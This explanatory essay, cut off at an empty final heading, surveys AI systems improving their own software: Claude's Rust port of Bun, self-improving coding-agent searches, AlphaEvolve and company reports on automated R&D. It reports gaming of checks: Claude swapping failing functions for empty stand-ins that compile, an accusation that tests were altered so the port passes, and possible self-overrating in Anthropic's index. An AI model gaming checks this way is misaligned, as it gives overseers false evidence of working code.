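Early on, the copies shared files and kept undoing one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He says he generally changed the process that produced bad code instead of correcting the code by hand.

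The reviewing copies also caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code passed a data channel to a C library that would close it a moment later. Rust automatically released the channel's memory when the surrounding block ended, so the library was left using freed memory and would then have released it a second time. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this type of error, but the compiler missed it because it can't track what a C library does with an address.

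### How reliable has the new version been?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, and its releases have used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the change and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) reports on his weblog that his own copy of Claude Code contained an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the translated program was running on millions of devices. Frequent crashes would have caused trouble at that scale, so the port works in the ordinary sense. But Claude Code is a single application and uses only some of Bun's features.

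Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported soon after the merge that critics had accused the project of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting bugs the Zig version didn't have. If the accusation is right, a fully passing suite is weaker evidence than it appears, though it is unclear how many tests were changed. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-standing user, complained in August of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests, and noted that an automated account had made 15,800 changes in a single month. Delays and a backlog are signs of a project under strain, but they don't show that the translated code is faulty.

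The stable release came on 20 August, six weeks after the date first announced. In *Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report fixing more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3. They also ran Bun on tests from Node.js, the older program Bun is designed to replace. Node's developers wrote those tests for their own program, so the tests are a more independent check than Bun's own suite. Bun passed 97% of the tests for several central components, including web requests and file handling, but only 22 of the 110 for the debugging interface. The release added 1,517 passing Node tests compared with version 1.3, so the program continued to improve despite the rewrite.

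Version 1.4.3, released by 10 October, fixed another 166 issues. These counts don't separate faults introduced by the translation from older faults or faults in new features. To find out whether the move to Rust made Bun more reliable, we would need crash rates from before and after the move, under the same use.

### Does the test suite explain the success?

Bun's tests clearly helped a lot. The code ran only after thousands of repairs, and in the final stages Claude used the failing tests to decide what to repair next. But Claude had other help that an agent starting from a written specification lacks. It could use the Zig program to settle any question about what the Rust program should do, including in cases that no specification would mention. The Rust compiler checked how the code handled memory. Sumner also knew the program thoroughly, watched the process for most of the 11 days and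 corrected it when it went wrong.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' translations of C libraries into Rust help to separate these factors. Given the original programs and compiler errors, but no test results, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests 62.3% of the time. The projects were hard and nobody supervised the model, but the result still suggests that a model with the original program and a compiler can get a sizeable share of translations wrong, and that repairing failures one test at a time fixes many of them.

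*SlopCodeBench* removes nearly all of this support. Its agents have no original program and no visible tests, and nobody corrects them. At the first checkpoint, before the agents had any earlier code to work around, only about a quarter of the programs passed every test. The comparison with Bun isn't exact, since the models, budgets and tasks differ, and the benchmark's short specifications leave agents more to guess than half a million lines of Zig do. Still, the benchmark's programs are far smaller than Bun, so size alone doesn't explain where models succeed.

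Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, introduces a second example from the same project, a TypeScript type checker translated from an existing one, typescript-go. It passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and runs roughly three to six times as fast as the standard checker. By August, according to a post that Piirainen quotes, "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude", so models probably wrote much of the checker. Once again, there was an existing program to copy and a large set of tests that other people had written.

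Both successes were also translations, so the old program defined the right behaviour and the tests could measure how closely the new one matched it. An agent trying to improve its own scaffold can also compare the new version with the old, but if the new one behaved exactly like the old one, nothing would have improved. Claude Code now runs on software that Claude translated, and a million checks could show that this software still behaved as before, but they would be little help in deciding whether a new prompt or tool had made Claude Code a better programmer.

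## Can an agent rewrite the software around its model and get better?

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest rule accepts a change only after a mathematical proof that it will help. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used a looser rule, judging each new version by how many tasks it solves from a test set. Agents built this way have made large gains on coding benchmarks without any change to the model inside them.

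### From proof to trial

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the strict version. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One part works on the machine's task. The other searches for a rewrite of the program, together with a proof that the rewrite would raise expected utility. This is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present step t to its last step T:

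u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that u will be higher if it makes the change now than if it leaves its program alone. Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search for other changes, so the proof must show that making this change now is better than waiting for a better one. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

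Such a proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the rewards, the resources each action uses and the ways the environment may respond. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot make some changes that would help. It also misses many others because it lacks the time or memory to find a proof.

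Nobody can even write down the axioms for a coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. To prove that the tool helps, we would need a theorem about how a model with billions of weights would use it on unspecified tasks. It is far easier to give the agent the tool and see whether it solves more tasks.

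STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, was an early self-improving system. It used one program to generate others and revised that program according to how well the others performed. Gödel Agent, from 2024, was a single agent that both worked on tasks and changed itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it changed itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in these systems did not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. For instance, an agent that gets better at answering exam questions may not get better at editing Python.

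SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025, avoids this problem because its tasks are programming tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) outlines its loop. SICA scores its versions on benchmarks and uses the best one so far to make the next edit. One sub-agent studies the earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it. Because SICA always builds on the current best, it abandons any version that scores slightly worse, even one that could have led to something better.

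### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues' answer was to keep an archive of every working version. The archive starts with a single agent, which consists of a frozen model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then produces one new agent:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
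2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the record of a task it failed and the benchmark's hidden tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own Python code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the search program discards it.
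5. A working child attempts 50 more tasks in the SWE-bench version of the experiment. If it solves over 40% and ranks among the top two so far, it attempts another 140.
6. The child joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight w:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. Suppose the archive holds one agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, one that solves 40% and has none, and one that solves 20% and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the search picks them 24%, 65% and 11% of the time. The search tends to move on from a top-scoring agent that already has many children, but even a weak agent always has some chance of being picked.

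The agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow. They could not touch the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

One of the most useful edits was to the file tool. The original could only show a whole file or overwrite a whole file, so an agent that used it to change one line in a file of 2,000 had to reproduce the other 1,999 without a mistake. A later agent could view a range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. In simplified form, the change to the editing function was:

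```
# before: the model supplies the whole file
def edit(path, file_text):
    write(path, file_text)

# after: the model supplies only the passage to change
def edit(path, old, new):
    write(path, read(path).replace(old, new))
```

Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account and use a second model to choose the best result.

### What it gained

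Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet both editing the agents and attempting the tasks. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best later agent solved 50.0%. A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with problems in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the edits, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the small subset that guided the search, it rose further, from 14.0% to 38.0%, probably in part because the search favoured agents that happened to do well on those tasks.

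Only 51.3% of the agents generated by self-modification in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. When a modification broke an agent, the search could return to an earlier version in the archive. The best agent's lineage included two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
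|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the agent made almost no progress, because one poor edit hindered every later one. The setup in the second row imitates SICA's rule of building on the current best version.

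The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, most of which was probably spent on testing. Scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the finished scaffolds without further changes. With the SWE-bench scaffold, o3-mini's score rose from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. They conclude that the improvements aren't tied to one model, but the Polyglot results give much weaker support for this. The Polyglot scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Both Claude models already scored at least as high with the first scaffold as o3-mini did with the best one, so the Polyglot edits seem mainly to have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

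### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores well will also produce good offspring. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that it holds only weakly. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and judge each agent by the results of its whole clade:

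CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. S is the number of tasks that agent a and its descendants have passed, and F is the number they have failed. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 24 and 21, so A's estimate is 75/180, or about 42%. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 and 36, so B's estimate is 93/180, or about 52%. A search guided by each agent's own score would favor building on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B.

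The search chooses agents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a clade with few results, so the search can choose a new line of descent even when its estimate isn't the highest. The method also tests agents one task at a time, so if a child fails its first nine tasks, the search can turn to a more promising agent. The older methods would keep using the testing budget on that child.

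Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's guide correlated with the eventual performance of the agents' descendants. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot for the clade estimate, and between 0.27 and 0.44 for the guides used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The gain in final scores was smaller. The best agent solved 56.67% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with between 50% and 53.33% for the two older systems, a difference of two to four tasks. The new method's efficiency is a more convincing advantage, since it used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. Wang and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper that repeated errors stopped SICA from modifying itself after it had spent 45% of its budget.

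The name comes from a theorem that a search with access to the true clade-metaproductivity of every agent could do what a Gödel machine does. The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, and proofs use no resources. The actual search has only an estimate based on a few dozen tasks, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate this quantity but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit is an improvement.

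### Giving the editor more to go on

The systems above differ mainly in how they choose an agent to edit. In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and changed what the editor sees when it makes a change. Its predecessors usually show the editor one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses among three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation uses one failed attempt, as before.
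- Reaction-norm mutation shows the editor the same agent's attempts at two different tasks and asks for a fix to a weakness that appears in both.
- Cross-lineage hybridization shows it two agents from different lines of descent attempting the same task. If one succeeded, the editor tries to work out what it did differently and adapt that to the agent that failed.

All three kinds of hybridization use records that the search has already produced, so they need no extra test runs. None of them copies code from one agent into another. The search prioritizes tasks that some agent has failed, which makes it more likely that two agents have attempted the same task.

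Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has a number of capabilities, some of them faulty, and solves a task only if every capability the task requires is sound. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is then

p = s × (share of suspected capabilities that are really faulty)

where s is the chance of a successful repair once the editor has picked a faulty capability. If a failed task requires five capabilities and one is faulty, an editor that picks among the five finds the fault 20% of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason and has only two capabilities in common with the first, the share rises to 50%. The calculation assumes that the editor can recognise when two failures have the same cause, which real logs may not make obvious.

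Both methods started with the same agent, used the same open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and had the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%, a lead of three tasks out of 60 for the new method. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold from Polyglot also raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer problems, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%.

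The evidence for the individual kinds of edit is weaker. Without hybridization, the search still had reaction-norm mutation but scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the 77.9% of its predecessor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which had neither technique. Either reaction-norm mutation doesn't help on its own or two runs of the same method can differ by several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limited how many runs they could report.

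### Keeping changes without scoring them

Testing every new agent is the expensive part of all these methods. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE, a method that skips this testing. The agent reads its own source code and proposes seven improvements, each addressing a specific limitation. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent agent. Fixed checks then discard any child that fails to compile or load or lacks a required function.

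The model then reads the surviving children's code and decides which changes work together, which duplicate each other and which conflict. It writes one new version that combines the compatible changes. In one case, a child had made the agent read a command's complete output, and another had made it report the exit status, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. The combined version did both. If the new version passes a stricter set of checks, including a trial of the agent's main loop, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays. The children don't attempt any benchmark tasks during this process.

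Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using the same starting agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the average score over three runs from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but these two had used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches. ELITE did best on tasks that no method had used in its search. Its agents rose from 64.0% to 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 64.0% to 69.3% on Polyglot, while the other methods' agents stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting scores.

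Without the fixed checks, ELITE's agents scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and fell to 51.3% and 45.3% on the other two benchmarks. So an agent can improve without measuring how well each change performs, at least over ten rounds, but it needs checks that the program still runs.

The table compares the SWE-bench runs. In each run, the agent could edit its scaffold's code, while the model and the search procedure stayed fixed.

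| System and source of the result | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | $22,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Ren and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (Ren and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 88.3% | $30 |
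| ELITE (Ren and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | $8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 93 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours on 8 GPUs |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the last two runs would cost about $1,500 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cost fell from $22,000 to $45 mostly because the later experiment used cheaper models. An attempt at one task cost about $6 in the original experiment and about 6 cents, including the cost of the edits, in the later one. A student can now afford experiments that only a well-funded laboratory could repeat in 2025.

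### How much of the gain is catching up?

A model can perform below its ability when its scaffold is poor. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very simple scaffold, and the changes it then made, such as replacing pieces of text instead of whole files and choosing among several attempts, were already familiar to people who build coding agents. The searches may have mostly rediscovered known good practice.

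The transfer experiments support this. The first scaffold limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with that scaffold, compared with 20.0% for the older model. With the improved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0%. Liu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With their starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the tasks and the smaller V4-Flash solved 50.0%. With the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold, the larger model solved 75.0% and the smaller one solved 66.7%.

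The timing of the gains supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues measured every accepted version from one ELITE run after the run had finished. The first accepted edit raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four added only 5 points in total. Seven changes fed into that first edit. Tested separately, six of them raised the score to between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh broke the agent and lowered the score to 3.3%. It is more likely that the starting agent had one or two serious weaknesses, which several of the changes happened to fix, than that six independent improvements were each worth about 20 points.

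A better test is to start from a scaffold that people have already refined. Ren and colleagues did this with mini-swe-agent, a small but established open-source scaffold, using Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot rose by 8 and 6 points. This time the first accepted edit added less than 2 points, and the rest came later. This was a single run, and the SWE-bench Pro gain amounts to seven tasks out of 60, but the improvement is hard to explain as catching up from a crude start.

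Agents produced by these searches have had mixed results against hand-built ones. Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent was about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but behind the best commercial ones. On Polyglot, their agent did far better than Aider, a coding tool that its developers had been testing on that benchmark for a year. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent, running on GPT-5, matched the top officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. These searches can therefore improve a scaffold roughly as well as a good engineering team can, but none of the results shows them doing much better.

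I think most of the improvement from a crude starting scaffold is catching up, perhaps four-fifths of it in the ELITE run. An agent can make that gain only once, but it is still useful because somebody would otherwise have to do the work for each new model.

### Do better agents make better edits?

Self-improvement becomes recursive only if an improved agent is also better at the next round of editing. This could plausibly happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its new file tool made it easier to edit any program, and the agent's own scaffold is a program.

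The most direct test is a version of the search in which the first agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves. The archive and the way of choosing parents stay the same. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained by the full method didn't depend on a better editor, though the other 11 might have. On the Polyglot subset, the corresponding figures are 14 and 10 points.

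Two other results suggest that this difference is real. When the agents making the edits could also improve, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the full method three times on Polyglot, and the average score was 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-editor version scored 28.0%, well below the full method's usual range.

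The comparison isn't completely fair, because the full method cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor version on SWE-bench. Both made 80 edits, but more of the full method's agents passed the first check and went on to the expensive tests. On the same budget, the fixed editor could have made many more attempts, though that might not have helped much, since Zhang and colleagues report that its gains tapered off early.

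If the improvements compounded, we might also expect the gains to grow from one round to the next, but they haven't in these experiments. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted edit helped by far the most, two later ones lowered the score, and the checks rejected the new version in two of the last three rounds. This is hard to interpret because an agent that already solves 82% of the benchmark's 60 tasks has only 11 left to gain. Harder tasks would leave more room for growing gains to show.

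An agent's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants do, which is a more serious problem for the idea that solving more tasks makes an agent a much better editor. Wang and colleagues found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44. Much of the skill in editing comes from the model, which is the same whether the scaffold is good or bad.

The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine also limits how much its agents can get better at improving themselves. The agents carry out the edits, but o1 chooses what to change, following a prompt the researchers wrote, and the search program selects which agent to modify. An agent that became excellent at programming would still receive suggestions of the same quality. Hyperagents, a 2026 system that Ren and colleagues describe briefly, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that directs improvement into one program that the agent can rewrite.

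## Can a model improve the code that trains and runs it?

An edit to an agent's scaffold can help the agent on its next task. Better serving code only makes the same model faster or cheaper to run, and better training code helps only models trained later.

### A network that edited its own design

Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, had a small language model rewrite the source code that defined its own network. The code was only a few lines long. In simplified form:

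```
config.num_layers = 2            # layers that read the input
config.num_decoder_layers = 2    # layers that write the output
config.num_heads = 8             # parallel units in each attention layer
config.d_ff = 1024               # width of the layers in between
model = T5ForConditionalGeneration(config)
```

To teach the model to edit such code, the researchers generated pairs of snippets that differed in one of these four numbers. The number of layers or heads went up or down by one, and the width changed by up to 50%. Because these changes were random, the model learned to make valid edits but not which ones help.

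The model then received its own source code and wrote eight edited versions. A program ran each version, discarded any that crashed, and trained the others for one pass over the same 1,024 examples. It kept the version with the lowest average loss, or the original if no version beat it. The network defined by that code was trained from scratch and wrote the next eight edits. The cycle ran ten times.

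Later versions tended to reach a lower loss, so the system improved its own design. But the improvement came from the selection step, since a short script that changed one number at random would have proposed much the same candidates. The task was also very narrow, because the model was getting better at imitating random changes to four numbers. In a second experiment, the same kind of model edited small image classifiers, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 20% to 70%. Trying more candidates per round helped much more than running more rounds, which again suggests that the gains came from selection rather than from improvements that build on each other.

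### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs and doesn't rewrite itself, but one of the programs it improved helps train Gemini, the model that writes its candidate programs.

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. For each new candidate, the software takes a parent and several other programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with a passage from the parent's code and a replacement for it. The software makes the replacement, scores the result and stores it in the database. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the software runs candidates on a small test before harder ones. In 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many edits, and the stronger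 Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

The program that matters here was a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This one multiplied matrices, which are large grids of numbers. They don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel works through them in blocks called tiles:

```
for i in range(0, n, tile):
    for j in range(0, n, tile):
        for k in range(0, n, tile):
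            C[i:i+tile, j:j+tile] += A[i:i+tile, k:k+tile] @ B[k:k+tile, j:j+tile]
```

Tile size has a large effect on speed but doesn't change the matrix product, apart from rounding. Small tiles make the chip fetch the same numbers repeatedly, while tiles that are too large overflow its fast memory. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no description of the hardware and worked only from measured running times.

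The rule it found for choosing tiles made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports. Amdahl's law explains why the second number is so much smaller. If a fraction f of the total time goes into one part of a program, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23 and a ratio of 0.99, f is about 0.05, so the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. On a run the size of Olmo 3's, a 1% saving would be about half a day and $27,500. Gemini's runs are presumably far larger, so the same percentage is worth much more to Google.

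Google DeepMind also reports that tuning a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation that relates each token to the others, by up to 32.5%. Improvements like this can speed up existing models as well as future ones.

This is a feedback loop, because Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models. A better Gemini should find better kernels, which make the next Gemini faster to train. But the loop is weak, because a 1% speedup only lets Google finish the same model slightly sooner or train it slightly longer, and the next search must start from code that is already faster.

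By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that Klarna, a payments company, used the tool to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers that July. Klarna's engineers write in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) that the search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. This is a customer's endorsement on a page that advertises the product, but a doubling at Klarna is compatible with a 1% gain at Google. The possible gain depends on how much room for improvement the existing code leaves, and Google had probably put more work into its training code.

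### Why a kernel is easier to check than a training method

AlphaEvolve's customers still have to write the evaluation function. This is fairly easy for a kernel, because an engineer can run the old and new versions on the same matrices, compare the results and time both. Each comparison may take a fraction of a second, so the search can run thousands of them.

The check isn't perfect. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept. A kernel might also fail only on matrices of an unusual shape, or make errors that are too small for the test to detect but build up over the hundreds of thousands of adjustments in a training run. But the old kernel defines the right answer, as Bun's Zig code did for its Rust translation.

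If a model proposes a new rule for adjusting the weights, the result can't be checked against the old output, because the new rule is meant to produce different, better weights. Somebody has to train a model with the rule to find out whether they are better. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with an edit of this kind, in which Gemini adds layers to an image classifier and changes its training rule. Training a small classifier for each candidate is affordable, but testing ten candidates at the scale of Olmo 3 would cost $27.5 million and occupy the same cluster for about a year and a half.

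Researchers therefore test new methods on small models, where results vary from run to run because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose the new method is better by δ points on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. If we train m models with each method and compare the averages, the chance that the worse method comes out ahead is about

Φ( −(δ/σ) × √(m/2) )

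where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true gain is half a point and the standard deviation is also half a point, a single run of each method picks the wrong one 24% of the time. Eight runs of each reduce this to about 2%, at eight times the cost.

More small runs can't settle whether a method will still help at full size. A case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows the difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovered:

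recovered share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments. The result then failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the measure was an imperfect guide to what Anthropic wanted.

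*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They recommend such systems for problems of improving one or a few numbers, but their scores on held-out data lagged behind the scores the search was raising, so they typically had to find out why and run the search again. They could do this because a probe takes little compute to train.

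### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their development work their models do. The figures are self-reported and measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the companies. Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply it to any contribution by AI to the next model, and others only to a process that runs without people.

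The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025. That figure covers lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Neither number is specific to the software that trains Claude or shows who decided what the code should do.

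Anthropic also has a test much closer to self-modification. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

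This is strong evidence that models have become much better at optimising a training program. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast, as the company warns. The test is also an easy kind, with a fixed goal, a correctness check and a timer.

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index, published by the company in September 2026, is a broader measure. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of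 the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it on its own.

The method leaves room for error. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, both steps could be biased in the same way. The scale's sharp boundaries may also exaggerate the speed of change, since a modest improvement can move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

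OpenAI has published less about its own use. Its Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs during that model's training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The team said it was surprised by how much this sped up its work, which is an impression rather than a measurement. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

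The Decoder reports on an experiment in which M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, tried to improve a model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round it analysed failures, changed some code, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal evaluations. It's unclear whether M2.7 was editing training code or a scaffold. A score on internal tests that guided the search may also overstate the gain on new tasks. MiniMax also says the model handles 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, with people making critical decisions.

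Outsiders rarely check such claims, but METR has reviewed the opposite claim, that a model could not yet do much research by itself. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily take over the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas.

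### Does more generated code mean faster progress?

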